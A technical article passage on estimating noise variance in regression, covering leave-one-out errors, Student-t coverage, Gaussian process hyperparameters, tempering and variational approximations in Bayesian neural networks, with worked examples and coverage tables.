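Cross-validation error overestimates the noise variance, because each held-out error includes error in the fitted function as well as noise. *Martingale posteriors for flexible regression via recursive least squares* (Agnoletto, Rigon and Dunson, 2026) gives a formula for the held-out error in linear and ridge regression. The error at point i when the model is fitted without it equals the ordinary residual divided by 1 − hᵢ, where the leverage hᵢ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the point pulls the fitted curve towards itself. In least squares the residual has variance σ²(1 − hᵢ), so the leave-one-out error has variance σ²/(1 − hᵢ). With ten measurements, five coefficients and equal leverages of 0.5, the squared training error averages 0.5σ² and the squared leave-one-out error averages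 2σ².

The leave-one-out error is a fair estimate of the whole predictive variance, so using it as σ² and then adding function uncertainty counts that uncertainty twice. Agnoletto and colleagues avoid this in their leave-one-out score by giving each held-out point the predictive variance σ²/(1 − hᵢ). Under Gaussian noise, the value of σ² that maximises the score is the average of eᵢ²/(1 − hᵢ), where eᵢ is the ordinary residual. In least squares, the expected value of this estimate is exactly the true noise variance.

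### A wrong value in a Gaussian process, and tempering

Adlam and colleagues, whose overestimate of the noise was described in the first section, also tested the correct value and an underestimate. The true σ was 0.1, and they assumed values of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, always with the kernel that had generated the data. With σ = 0.01, an interval based on the noise term alone would cover only 16% of new observations, even if it were centred on the true curve.

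To study the effect of these errors, they varied the temperature T of the posterior. Setting a temperature means raising the posterior density to the power 1/T and rescaling it to a total probability of one. A temperature below 1 ("cold") concentrates the posterior, and one above 1 spreads it out. Negative log-likelihood on test data was lowest at T = 1 when the assumed σ was correct, at T < 1 when σ was too large, and at T > 1 when σ was too small.

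The reason is a short piece of algebra. Up to a constant, the log posterior of the function values f at the training inputs is

−Σ(yᵢ − fᵢ)² / (2σ²) − ½ fᵀK⁻¹f.

Dividing by T gives

−Σ(yᵢ − fᵢ)² / (2Tσ²) − ½ fᵀ(TK)⁻¹f,

which is the log posterior of a Gaussian process with noise variance Tσ² and kernel TK. In the predicted mean, T cancels:

Tk∗ᵀ(TK + Tσ²I)⁻¹y = k∗ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y.

The variance of the function is multiplied by T. The variance of a new observation is also multiplied by T, provided the modeller also adds Tσ² instead of the original σ² at prediction.

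Tempering in this form corrects the width of the intervals but does not change the fitted curve. If the assumed σ is 1 and the true value is 0.1, T = 0.01 gives the correct noise variance. But it also divides the prior variance of the function by 100, so the ratio of noise to prior variance is unchanged and the curve stays just as oversmoothed. Learning σ² with the prior variance held fixed changes this ratio, so it can improve the curve too.

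Some researchers temper only the likelihood, raising it to a power λ. Zhang (2024), in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, shows that the result is still an ordinary Bayesian posterior, with a different likelihood and prior. If the noise is Gaussian with a known, constant variance σ², tempering changes the variance to σ²/λ and leaves the prior unchanged. (The thesis prints σ²/λ², but multiplying the squared error in the exponent by λ gives σ²/λ.) If σ² has its own prior, a power above 1 also shifts that prior towards smaller noise, and the shift grows with the number of observations.

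Pitas and Arbel (2023), in *The Fine Print on Tempered Posteriors*, dispute the idea that temperature simply corrects a wrong noise level or prior. They trained image classifiers ten times on each dataset and fitted a Gaussian approximation to the posterior around each set of trained weights. At the same temperature, test accuracy differed between the ten networks, although the likelihood and the label noise were the same. This doesn't affect the algebra for Gaussian processes, and classification accuracy is very different from regression coverage, but it is a good reason not to infer a network's true noise variance from its best temperature.

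### Coverage in linear regression

Suppose n measurements follow y = Xβ + ε, where X is an n × p matrix of inputs, β holds p coefficients and the noise has constant variance σ². Least squares gives the estimate β̂ and the residual sum of squares RSS. Standard theory supplies the following:

- At a new input x∗, the prediction error y∗ − x∗ᵀβ̂ is Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ²(1 + h∗), where h∗ = x∗ᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x∗. The 1 is the noise and h∗ is the function uncertainty.
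- RSS/σ² has a chi-squared distribution with n − p degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of n − p squared standard Gaussians.
- The prediction error and RSS are independent.

Let s² = RSS/(n − p). The prediction error divided by s√(1 + h∗) then has a Student-t distribution with n − p degrees of freedom. This distribution resembles a Gaussian but has heavier tails, especially when n − p is small. Any interval of the form x∗ᵀβ̂ ± c·s√(1 + h∗) therefore has coverage P(|t| ≤ c), and the treatments of σ² differ only in c.

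With n = 10 and p = 5, the maximum likelihood estimate of σ², RSS/n, is half of s². Using it with the usual 1.96 gives c = 1.96 × √0.5 = 1.39 and coverage of 77.6%. Dividing RSS by n − p instead gives c = 1.96 and coverage of 89.3%.

Averaging over σ² needs a prior. *Introduction to Bayesian Regression*, a textbook chapter, uses a flat prior for the coefficients and one proportional to 1/σ² for the noise variance. The joint posterior is then proportional to

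(σ²)^(−n/2 − 1) exp{−[RSS + (β − β̂)ᵀXᵀX(β − β̂)] / (2σ²)}.

Integrating over the p coefficients multiplies this by (σ²)^(p/2), up to a constant, and leaves

(σ²)^(−(n − p)/2 − 1) exp{−RSS / (2σ²)}.

Under this posterior, RSS/σ² again has a chi-squared distribution with n − p degrees of freedom, but now RSS is known and σ² is uncertain. Averaging the Gaussian prediction over σ² gives a Student-t distribution with n − p degrees of freedom, centred on x∗ᵀβ̂ with scale s√(1 + h∗). *Bayesian inference under small sample size* (2020) obtains the same degrees of freedom for a general number of coefficients. For n = 10 and p = 5, the multiplier is c = 2.57 and coverage is exactly 95%.

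| Measurements | Coefficients | Plug-in RSS/n, 1.96 | Plug-in RSS/(n − p), 1.96 | Averaging over σ² | Student-t multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 77.6% | 89.3% | 95% | 2.57 |
| 10 | 2 | 88.2% | 91.4% | 95% | 2.31 |
| 50 | 5 | 93.0% | 94.4% | 95% | 2.01 |
| 50 | 2 | 93.9% | 94.4% | 95% | 2.01 |

With 50 measurements, the choice hardly matters. The textbook chapter's model predicts body fat from waist measurement for 252 men, with a residual standard error of 4.88 percentage points. For a man with an average waist, the Student-t interval is ± 9.62 percentage points and the maximum likelihood plug-in interval is ± 9.54.

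These coverages hold for every true β and σ, unlike the guarantee in the previous section, which held only on average over the prior. Rescaling the measurements, or adding a linear function of the inputs to them, changes β and σ, but it moves the interval and the new observation together, so it can't change whether the interval contains the observation. Priors that match this symmetry, including 1/σ² here, are called right-invariant. *On an exact probability matching property of right-invariant priors* (2002) proves that, under such priors, certain Bayesian prediction regions have exactly their stated coverage in repeated experiments.

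Bolik and Hofmann (2024), in *Optimality of Right-Invariant Priors*, study the whole predictive distribution rather than a single interval. They measure its expected loss in log-likelihood relative to a forecast made with the true parameters. For Gaussian data, and for Gaussian processes with a fixed length-scale, averaging under the right-invariant prior minimizes the worst-case value of this loss. Other methods may do better for some parameter values.

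Coverage on the training data would not have revealed the differences in the table. Even when σ is known, a training point with leverage 0.5 has a residual variance of 0.5σ², while the prediction interval is calculated from a variance of 1.5σ². A nominal 95% interval therefore contains the training observation 99.9% of the time. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Analysis of Linear Shock Compression Data* (2026), which fits straight lines to shock wave velocities, uses coverage on its training data mainly as a rough check for problems with the fit.

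### Removing the bias and averaging

Moving from the maximum likelihood plug-in to the Student-t interval makes two repairs. One removes the bias in the noise estimate and the other allows for its uncertainty. A modeller can make either without the other. For example, one could hold the coefficients at their best fit, treat them as known, and average over σ² alone. The posterior for σ² then has n degrees of freedom instead of n − p. For n = 10 and p = 5, the four combinations give:

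| | No averaging over σ² | Averaging over σ² |
|---|---|---|
| Bias left in (n) | 77.6% | 82.4% |
| Bias removed (n − p) | 89.3% | 95% |

Averaging over σ² improves coverage little here if the estimate of σ² still treats the fitted coefficients as the true ones. With five coefficients, removing the bias improves coverage more than averaging does. With two, removing the bias adds 3.2 points and averaging then adds a similar 3.6.

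On average, RSS/n is 1 − p/n times the true noise variance, so its bias depends on p/n. The uncertainty in the estimate depends on the degrees of freedom, n − p. This uncertainty lowers coverage even when the estimate is right on average, because an underestimate loses more coverage than an equal overestimate gains. With five degrees of freedom, s falls below 0.7σ in 22% of datasets. Intervals that plug in the unbiased estimate fall short of nominal coverage by about 28/(n − p) percentage points, so reducing the shortfall to one point takes about 28 degrees of freedom.

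The order of the calculation also matters. MacKay's *Hyperparameters* compares integrating over the weights and then maximising over the hyperparameters with integrating over the hyperparameters and then maximising over the weights. In one example, four quantities have measured values of 3.2, −3.2, 2.8 and −2.8, each with noise standard deviation 1, and share a Gaussian prior of unknown variance. Both orders shrink the estimates slightly, to about ±2.8 and ±2.5. MacKay then adds four unmeasured quantities, which should change nothing. Integrating over the weights first leaves the estimates unchanged, but integrating over the prior variance first pulls the estimates of the four measured quantities to within 0.04 of zero, with error bars of only 0.11.

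For the noise variance, the wrong order has the opposite effect and makes the model follow the data too closely. MacKay advises integrating over as many variables as possible, which usually means the weights, because they far outnumber the hyperparameters.

A good fixed σ can still give better coverage than a plug-in estimate. With a flat prior on the coefficients, the assumed σ doesn't affect the fitted line, so the formula 2Φ(1.96k) − 1 holds even when function uncertainty is large. For n = 10 and p = 5, a fixed σ that is 18% too small has the same coverage as the unbiased plug-in, 89.3%. A laboratory that knows σ to within 15% would therefore get coverage closer to 95% by fixing it than by using either plug-in estimate. If it knows σ exactly, its intervals cover 95%, and the Student-t intervals are on average 25% wider because they have to account for estimating σ from ten measurements.

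Coverage can also be close to 95% by accident. With n = 10, p = 5 and equal leverages, using the leave-one-out error as σ² gives 96.1% coverage. On average, this estimate is twice the true noise variance, which happens to make up for using the normal quantile, 1.96, instead of the t quantile, 2.57.

### Shrunken weights and the effective number of parameters

Bayesian neural networks rarely have flat priors. A Gaussian prior pulls the weights towards zero, so a weight that the data barely constrain fits hardly any noise. Subtracting the full number of weights would then overcorrect, and n − p would be negative if there were more weights than measurements.

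MacKay, in *Bayesian Interpolation*, replaces p with an effective number of parameters for models that are linear in their weights. In suitable coordinates, the data determine each direction a in weight space with precision λₐ, and the prior has precision α in every direction. (Precision is one divided by the variance.) The posterior mean in direction a is the least-squares value multiplied by λₐ/(λₐ + α), and the effective number of parameters is the sum of these factors:

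γ = Σ λₐ/(λₐ + α).

The value of σ² that maximises the marginal likelihood then satisfies

σ² = RSS/(n − γ).

Suppose five weights have λₐ/α equal to 100, 20, 4, 1 and 0.1. Their factors are 0.99, 0.95, 0.80, 0.50 and 0.09, so γ is 3.33. With ten measurements, the denominator is 6.67 rather than the 5 used in least squares. The equation takes a few iterations to solve because λₐ depends on σ². A larger noise variance makes the data less informative and reduces γ, which changes the estimate.

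In this form the correction is right on average over the prior, but not for every set of true weights. A direction with a factor of 0.5 contributes 0.5σ² to the residual sum of squares on average over the prior. If its true weight is zero, the expected contribution is only 0.25σ². If the true weight is two prior standard deviations from zero, the expected contribution is 1.25σ², because the fit shrinks a real effect and leaves part of it in the residuals. A prior that is too tight can therefore inflate the noise estimate.

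The noise estimate is still uncertain. MacKay gives the variance of log σ² as approximately 2/(n − γ), which is 0.30 in the example, so one standard deviation is a factor of 1.7 in σ². As a rule of thumb, MacKay suggests that a plug-in value for the prior precision α is often good enough once the data determine about three parameters well. That standard would be too lenient for the noise variance, because an unbiased plug-in with three degrees of freedom gives only 85.5% coverage in the exact linear calculation. A Student-t interval with n − γ degrees of freedom is a natural approximation. In the example n − γ is 6.67, so the multiplier would be about 2.39.

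Such an interval no longer has exact coverage, no matter how well the modeller handles σ². *Bayes-optimal prediction with frequentist coverage control* (2021) points out that a Bayesian interval with shrunken coefficients is centred on a biased estimate, so its coverage varies with the true coefficients. The paper uses the same prior to construct another interval, in which the allowed deviation from the estimate depends on the candidate value of y∗. This interval has exact coverage for every β, even when σ² is unknown, although it is then only approximately the best one under the prior.

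### Where the exactness ends

The Student-t result depends on a geometry that nonlinear models lack. In linear least squares, the possible fitted values form a flat p-dimensional space, and RSS measures the noise in the remaining n − p dimensions. The possible outputs of a network form a curved surface, so RSS/σ² no longer has an exact chi-squared distribution and need not be independent of the prediction error. In *On predictive probability matching priors*, Sweeting (2008) looks for priors that make Bayesian and frequentist predictive probabilities agree approximately for general models, and studies the part of the coverage error proportional to 1/n.

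MacKay's formula for γ is exact when the squared error and the log prior are quadratic in the weights. For a network, it requires a linear approximation around one set of trained weights. A network with one input and 50 hidden units has 151 weights, so with 20 measurements n − p is −131, which is meaningless. The approximate γ cannot exceed 20, so n − γ is never negative. But this γ describes the network only near the trained weights, and other weights may fit the data equally well with a different γ.

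The approximation is least reliable for a flexible network with a weak prior, because RSS and n − γ both approach zero. If the correct γ is 19 but the linear approximation gives 18, the denominator is 2 instead of 1, which halves the estimated noise variance. A Gaussian process avoids this error because γ is exact for given hyperparameters, but the length-scale is usually unknown too and has to be estimated from the same 20 measurements.

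## Learning the noise variance in a Gaussian process

In linear regression, the form of the curve is known in advance except for a few coefficients. A Gaussian process has a length-scale ℓ and a signal variance s², the prior variance of the function at any single input. The modeller usually has to learn both from the same measurements as the noise variance σ². With few measurements, different combinations of the three can fit the data about equally well, as Rasmussen and Williams's example in the first section showed.

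### Fit and complexity

For n measurements y and a prior mean of zero, the log marginal likelihood is

log p(y) = −½ yᵀC⁻¹y − ½ log|C| − (n/2) log 2π, with C = K + σ²I.

The first term measures fit by comparing the size of the measurements with the variances and correlations in C, and it rises towards zero as s² or σ² grows. The second term penalises that growth. The determinant |C| measures how large a range of datasets is plausible under the model, and a model that spreads its probability over a larger range assigns less probability to each dataset.

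With a single measurement, C is s² + σ², and the likelihood is highest when s² + σ² = y². The split between signal and noise doesn't affect the likelihood. Separating the two requires several measurements, because function values at nearby inputs vary together and noise does not.

Multiplying s² and σ² by the same constant multiplies C by that constant. At the constant that maximizes the marginal likelihood, the fit term is exactly −n/2 whatever the length-scale, so settings scaled this way differ only in their complexity term.

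### Ten readings and three ways to explain them

Suppose ten sensors are evenly spaced around a ring of radius 1 and record these deviations from a design temperature: 1.5, 1.0, 0.4, −0.6, −0.9, −1.5, −0.2, 0.1, −0.2 and 0.4. The kernel is the squared exponential, s² exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the straight-line distance between two sensors, which is 0.62 for neighbours.

The squared readings add up to 7.08. One broad wave around the ring accounts for 5.49 of this, and finer ripples for the other 1.59. The ripples could be noise or part of the function. For each of three length-scales, the table gives values of s² and σ that roughly maximise the marginal likelihood. The last two columns show 95% prediction intervals for a new reading, first at an existing sensor and then midway between two sensors.

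| ℓ | s² | σ | Fit term | Complexity term | Log marginal likelihood | At a sensor | Midway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0 | −4.98 | 4.27 | −9.90 | ± 0 | ± 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.26 | −4.92 | 4.66 | −9.45 | ± 0.66 | ± 0.66 |
| 1.5 | 1.30 | 0.38 | −4.96 | 3.96 | −10.19 | ± 0.89 | ± 0.89 |

With ℓ = 0.5, the function is wiggly and passes through every reading, while with ℓ = 1.5 it is close to a single wave and the model treats the ripples as noise. The wiggly version is only 1.3 times as likely as the smooth one, but its interval midway between sensors is little more than a third as wide. Between the sixth and seventh sensors, for example, the wiggly version predicts −0.97 ± 0.32 and the smooth one −0.76 ± 0.89. If the smooth version is right, the wiggly version's interval will contain only 48% of new readings there.

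*Adaptive Gaussian process surrogates for Bayesian inference* (Takhtaganov and Müller, 2018) describes the same difficulty in general terms. With few training inputs, the log marginal likelihood can be nearly flat, so many settings fit the data and the maximum varies a good deal from one dataset to the next.

The data cannot distinguish the function's variance, s², from the noise variance, σ², when the length-scale is much shorter than the distance between inputs. K is then s² times the identity matrix, and the data determine only the sum s² + σ². For the ring, attributing all the variance to the function gives the same log marginal likelihood, −12.46, as attributing it all to noise. The prediction at any new position is also the same, 0 ± 1.65. The predictions differ only for a second reading at an existing sensor, which should equal the first if there is no noise but can fall anywhere within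 ± 1.65 if all the variance is noise.

An optimiser can get stuck in this region if there are many input dimensions. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) show in *Standard Gaussian Process Can Be Excellent for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* that the squared exponential kernel's gradient with respect to the length-scale can fall below a computer's rounding error. For two random points in a unit cube and a starting length-scale of 0.5, this happens with probability above 99% with 205 or more dimensions. In their experiments with 500 training points, the length-scales then barely moved, and the test error was about the same as from predicting the mean. Such a fit could still have coverage near 95%, because its intervals would reflect the overall spread of the data.

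### Why the noise estimate can fall to zero

The slope of the log marginal likelihood with respect to σ² is

½ [yᵀC⁻²y − tr(C⁻¹)],

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. If the slope is negative at σ² = 0, adding a little noise makes the data less likely, and the search ends at zero. For the ring with ℓ = 0.5 and s² = 0.57, the two terms in the bracket are 27.0 and 33.1, so the slope is about −3.1.

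In linear regression this cannot happen unless the line passes through every point. A Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel can pass through any set of readings at distinct inputs, so σ² = 0 is always possible. The likelihood at σ² = 0 depends on how plausible that curve is under the prior. If the length-scale is short, a rippling curve is quite plausible.

A zero estimate does the most damage close to existing measurements, where noise should make up most of the interval.

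### Repeated inputs

The difference between two readings at the same input doesn't depend on the function, so its distribution is N(0, 2σ²) for any kernel and length-scale. Suppose the laboratory reads three of its sensors again and finds differences of 0.3, −0.5 and 0.4. These differences rule out a noise variance of exactly zero. Even at σ = 0.05, their log-likelihood is only −44.8, compared with −1.6 at σ = 0.26 and −1.8 at σ = 0.38.

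The repeated measurements rule out a rapidly varying function with no noise, but they barely distinguish between the other two explanations. The three differences between repeats give an estimated noise variance of σ² = 0.083, or σ = 0.29, with a standard error of 82% of the true variance. Repeating the measurements at all ten sensors would reduce the standard error to 45%. The estimate would still be imprecise, but it would not depend on the kernel being right.

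When there are no exact repeats, pairs of close inputs can partly replace them in estimating the noise variance. In *Robust Prediction Variance Estimation for Gaussian Process Regression Under Covariance Smoothness Misspecification*, Rivera (2026) estimates it from an empirical semivariogram, which is half the average squared difference between readings a given distance apart. Rivera calculates the semivariogram at the two shortest distances and extends the line through those two values to distance zero. This works only if some inputs are close enough for the function to change little between them.

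### Priors on the noise variance

A prior on σ² adds its logarithm to the log marginal likelihood, and with ten points this can easily determine which explanation is more probable. Suppose earlier work suggests that σ is about 0.3, and we use a log-normal prior with that median and a standard deviation of a factor of two. The wiggly fit with σ = 0.05 still has a log marginal likelihood of −9.90. The prior lowers this by 3.34, but lowers the value for the smooth fit by only 0.06. Without the prior, the wiggly fit was 1.3 times as likely as the smooth one. With it, the wiggly fit's posterior density is 20 times lower than the smooth fit's.

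The prior proportional to 1/σ², which gave exact coverage in linear regression, cannot be used here. In linear regression, the likelihood goes to zero as σ² does, because the fit leaves some residuals. For the ring with ℓ = 0.5, the likelihood instead approaches e^(−9.90), which is positive. The integral of 1/σ² near zero is infinite, so the posterior has infinite mass there and is not a probability distribution. Repeated inputs with different readings remove the problem, because they make the likelihood go to zero as σ² does.

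Replacing the 1/σ² prior with a very vague proper prior only hides this problem. A gamma prior on 1/σ² with both parameters equal to 0.001 is nearly flat in log σ² until σ² drops to about 0.001, and falls steeply below that. Without repeats, this arbitrary cut-off can determine how much posterior probability lies near σ² = 0. The cut-off also depends on the units of measurement.

The half-normal prior that Allec and Ziatdinov used for their networks has its highest density at σ = 0, so a search for the single most probable setting can still return zero. Averaging over settings is safer because it depends on probability rather than peak density, and a half-normal prior with scale 1 puts only 4% of its probability below 0.05. A log-normal prior has zero density at σ = 0, which keeps even the single best estimate away from zero. But if the assumed median is badly wrong, ten readings will do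 little to correct it.

### Averaging over the hyperparameters

A fully Bayesian Gaussian process puts priors on ℓ, s² and σ² and averages the predictions over their joint posterior. The integral over functions still has a closed form, so the Markov chain has to explore only the few hyperparameters. A simple version works like this:

1. Start from some setting, and calculate its log marginal likelihood plus its log prior.
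2. Propose a nearby setting at random, and calculate the same sum.
3. Move to the new setting if its sum is higher. If it is lower by an amount δ, move with probability e^(−δ), and otherwise stay.
4. Repeat many times, discard the early steps, and keep the rest as a sample from the posterior.

If the prior were equal at both settings, a proposed jump from the wiggly fit to the smooth one would succeed with probability 0.74.

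Each retained setting gives a Gaussian prediction, and the final predictive distribution is their average. Its variance is the average of their variances plus the variance of their means, as it was for sampled networks. If the three rows of the table were the whole posterior, their weights, in proportion to their likelihoods, would be 0.30, 0.47 and 0.23. For a second reading at the first sensor, the predicted means are 1.50, 1.28 and 1.05, and the variances are 0, 0.113 and 0.206. The weighted average of the variances is 0.100 and the weighted variance of the means is 0.027, which gives an interval of about ± 0.70.

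The best single row gave ± 0.66, so averaging adds little to it. But an optimiser that stopped at the first row would have given an interval of zero width, so in this small example averaging mostly protects against stopping at a poor maximum.

Most of the computation in each step goes into factorising an n × n matrix, which takes about n³/3 multiplications. With 100 measurements, 50,000 steps take about 17 billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in about a minute. With 2,000 measurements, each step takes 8,000 times as many. Maximisation often needs only a few hundred evaluations, so it saves a lot of time on large datasets but little on small ones.

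Chains can also fail to explore the posterior. Ji, Yuchi and colleagues (2023), in *Conglomerate Multi-Fidelity Gaussian Process Modeling, with Application to Heavy-Ion Collisions*, ran five chains of 10,000 steps, discarded the first half of each and kept every fiftieth step of the rest, which left 500 settings. This worked for one of their two kernels. With the other, the chains mixed poorly and were numerically unstable, and they recommend averaging only for the first kernel.

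### Why plug-in intervals are usually too narrow

The closed-form variance assumes that the hyperparameters are known. Zimmerman and Cressie showed in 1992 what this leaves out. The error of a plug-in prediction has two parts: the error that would remain with the true hyperparameters, and the gap between that ideal prediction and the plug-in one. For Gaussian data the two parts are uncorrelated, so

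true error variance = ideal variance + average squared gap.

The plug-in formula estimates only the ideal variance. Rivera notes that the shortfall is worst with small samples, weak correlation or the wrong smoothness.

When the kernel has the right form, the second term shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Rivera proves that it need not shrink to zero when the kernel has the wrong smoothness. In that case the prediction weights remain wrong no matter how densely the measurements fill a fixed region, and the excess error tends to a positive constant. The proof assumes a known noise variance, so the failure does not come from estimating σ².

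The accompanying simulation did estimate it. Rivera generated 1,000 datasets for each case, with inputs on a regular grid in a square, a signal variance of 5.5 and a noise variance of 0.55. The fitted model always had a squared exponential kernel, whose functions are infinitely smooth. The true functions came either from that kernel or from the Matérn family, which has an adjustable smoothness. These are the coverages of nominal 95% plug-in intervals for the function near the centre of the square:

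| True function | 36 points | 49 points | 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| As smooth as assumed | 91% | 92% | 94% |
| Twice differentiable | 84% | 84% | 88% |
| Once differentiable | 76% | 79% | 82% |
| Continuous but not differentiable | 62% | 69% | 63% |

More data nearly close the gap in the first row, but not in the last. A bootstrap correction for uncertainty in the hyperparameters raised coverage to 96% with 36 points and the right kernel, but only to 69% with 100 points and the roughest function. Averaging over σ², s² and ℓ under the same kernel would probably also leave coverage too low for that function, because no setting of the kernel has the right smoothness. Rivera's own correction, which rescales the variance using cross-validation errors, reached 86%.

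The wrong kernel also makes the estimate of the noise variance σ² too large. A very smooth function cannot follow the short-range roughness, so maximum likelihood assigns part of it to the noise. Rivera's intervals are for the function and do not include this extra noise. Prediction intervals for new readings would include it, so their coverage would look better than the table suggests.

For the roughest function with 100 points, the average interval near the centre implies a plug-in function variance of 0.29, but the true error variance was about 4.3 times as large, or 1.26. By a rough calculation, if the model added the true noise variance of 0.55, its prediction intervals there would cover about 82% of new readings. If it overestimated the noise variance by a factor of 2.8, they would cover the nominal 95%, even though the function interval covered the true value only 63% of the time.

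### How much averaging recovers

Uncertainty about σ² is easy to handle when the length-scale ℓ and the noise-to-signal ratio σ²/s² are known and only the overall scale is not. With a prior proportional to 1/s², the prediction then follows a Student-t distribution with n degrees of freedom. Muré states this for data without noise, and the algebra is the same when the noise variance is a fixed multiple of the signal variance. A 95% interval that instead used the maximum-likelihood scale and the normal multiplier 1.96 would have 92.2% coverage with ten points and 94.1% with 30, averaged over functions drawn from the prior. Learning the ratio and the length-scale is harder.

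In Muré's 30-point simulations, averaging over the length-scales instead of plugging in their maximum-likelihood values raised coverage from about 89% to about 95%. The gain came from the length-scales alone, because the data had no noise and every version, including the plug-in ones, averaged over the signal variance. Plugging in the most probable length-scales under the posterior gave 90% to 92%.

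The maximum-likelihood intervals were on average 6% to 8% shorter than intervals based on the true hyperparameters. An interval that was only 8% too short would still cover about 93%, so the rest of the lost coverage must come from badly placed centres and from datasets whose intervals were much too short. Averaging made the intervals 8% to 16% longer than the ideal ones, a fairly small increase for the coverage it restored.

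In Muré's ten-dimensional test, coverage after averaging ranged from 80% to 93%. The best layout was an ordinary Latin hypercube, which spreads the points evenly along each input and had plug-in coverage of 89%. The worst was a design optimised to keep all points far apart, with plug-in coverage of 74%. Without pairs of points close together, it is hard to tell how quickly the function varies. Noisy data also require close pairs to separate noise from rapid variation, so a design that spreads its points as far apart as possible may be a poor one for learning σ².

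Ji and colleagues also compared plug-in estimates with averaging, using a simulator whose accuracy depends on the size of its computational mesh. They trained on 50 coarse-mesh runs and predicted the output for an infinitely fine mesh at 1,000 test inputs:

| Test function | Plug-in coverage | Coverage after averaging | Plug-in mean squared error | Mean squared error after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
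| Currin, two inputs | 82.3% | 86.7% | 0.621 | 0.615 |
| Park, four inputs | 78.4% | 83.4% | 6.041 | 6.396 |

Averaging recovered about a third of the missing coverage and changed the predictions little. The simulator is deterministic, so the comparison involves length-scales, signal variances and mesh effects, but no noise variance. It also used only one training set per function. Over 20 repeats, the plug-in method's average coverages were 83.2% and 76.4%, so those training sets were not unusual for that method, but no such repeats are available for averaging. The remaining shortfall is not surprising, because predicting the output for an infinitely fine mesh requires extrapolating beyond the training data.

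### Overconfidence with a known noise level

Hadji and Szábo (2019), in *Can We Trust Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification from Gaussian Process Priors*, prove a stronger negative result about plug-in length-scales. They study an idealised form of regression in which the data are the function's Fourier coefficients, each with independent Gaussian noise of known variance 1/n. The prior variance of coefficient i is e^(−i/a)/a, which closely resembles a squared exponential kernel. Here a acts as an inverse length-scale, and they choose it by maximising the marginal likelihood.

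Some functions have squared coefficients that stay between two constant multiples of i^(−1−2β), for some β > 0. Their fine detail fades as a power of the frequency, whereas the prior assumes it fades exponentially. For every such function, the probability that the 95% posterior region contains it tends to zero as n grows. Widening the region by any factor that grows more slowly than √(log n) does not prevent this.

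The cause is oversmoothing. The estimated a is too small, so the posterior for the high-frequency coefficients is concentrated very close to zero. The combined size of the true coefficients is larger than the radius of the region.

This theorem applies only to the plug-in estimate of a, not to averaging over a. Its region is a ball around the whole estimated function, measured by average squared distance, rather than an interval at one input. For very smooth functions, whose coefficients fade exponentially, Hadji and Szábo prove that widening the region by a large enough constant gives adequate coverage. For the rougher functions, multiplying the estimate of a by log n restores coverage, again with a constant widening.

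Their regression simulation is closer to practice and does estimate the noise variance, whose true value was 0.5. They repeated it 100 times at each sample size. At one input, the plug-in intervals for the function covered its true value 84% of the time with 100 points and 57% with 1,000. At the function's peak, coverage was 1% and 0%. Multiplying the estimated scaling parameter by log n raised coverage at the peak to 35% with 100 points and 50% with 1,000, and made the intervals about twice as wide.

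Prediction intervals in the same experiment would probably have had coverage close to the nominal rate. With 100 points, the intervals for the function were about ± 0.20, so a fitted curve about 0.43 too low at the peak would produce their 1% coverage there. The noise standard deviation was larger, at 0.71. If the noise estimate was accurate, nominal 95% prediction intervals would still have covered about 91% of new readings at the peak.

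## How the approximation of the weight posterior changes coverage

Once its hyperparameters are fixed, a Gaussian process has an exact formula for the uncertainty about the function. A neural network has no such formula, so its posterior over the weights has to be approximated. Two networks with the same prior, data and noise variance σ² can therefore give very different intervals if different algorithms approximate their posteriors.

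### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats the weights w as the position of a ball rolling over a landscape. The height at w is −log p(w) − log p(D | w), so weights with high posterior density lie in the valleys.

1. Give the ball a random momentum.
2. Follow it for many small steps. The slope of the landscape changes the momentum, and the momentum changes the weights.
3. Compare the total energy, height plus kinetic energy, at the start and the end. Exact motion would conserve it, but the small steps introduce an error. If the energy has risen by δ, accept the new weights with probability e^(−δ), and otherwise stay at the old ones. If it has fallen, accept them.
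4. Repeat, and keep the weights from each round as samples.

A long enough run of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples the exact posterior, so the uncertainty about the function is correct for the chosen model. In practice, a chain can stay in one region of high posterior probability and miss the others. The method is also slow. For their reference samples, Staber and Da Veiga ran three chains of 200 rounds with 10,000 small steps each, which required six million gradients over the full training set, and kept 300 sets of weights. The No-U-Turn Sampler is a version that chooses the number of small steps automatically. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, described earlier, needs less computation because it uses small batches of data and skips the acceptance test, but this biases its samples.

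### Mean-field variational inference

Mean-field variational inference gives each weight an independent Gaussian with mean μᵢ and standard deviation sᵢ. Training draws weights wᵢ = μᵢ + sᵢεᵢ, where εᵢ is standard Gaussian noise, and calculates the log-likelihood of the data minus a penalty for the distance between the fitted distribution and the prior. It then adjusts every μᵢ and sᵢ to increase this value. This brings the fitted distribution as close to the posterior in Kullback–Leibler divergence as independent Gaussians allow.

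Independence causes the trouble. Suppose a network has two hidden units whose output is 1 wherever there are data, and only one of them stays active in a gap between two clusters. With output weights w₁ and w₂, the function is w₁ + w₂ at the data and w₁ in the gap. Both weights have a standard Gaussian prior, and there are ten measurements with σ² = 0.04. The data determine the sum closely but say little about either weight alone. The best independent Gaussians have the variance that each weight would have if the other were known:

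| | Function variance, exact | Function variance, mean-field | 95% prediction interval, exact | 95% prediction interval, mean-field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the data | 0.004 | 0.008 | ± 0.41 | ± 0.43 |
| In the gap | 0.501 | 0.004 | ± 1.44 | ± 0.41 |

The mean-field interval is slightly too wide at the data. In the gap it would contain only 42% of new observations.

Foong and colleagues proved a general version of this in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020). They studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, whose output is zero for negative inputs and equals the input for positive ones. In some simple cases, neither mean-field Gaussians nor Monte Carlo dropout can produce much more uncertainty between two well-separated clusters of data than at the clusters. Deeper networks can represent the extra uncertainty, but in their experiments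 variational training often did not produce it.

### Laplace, SWAG, dropout and ensembles

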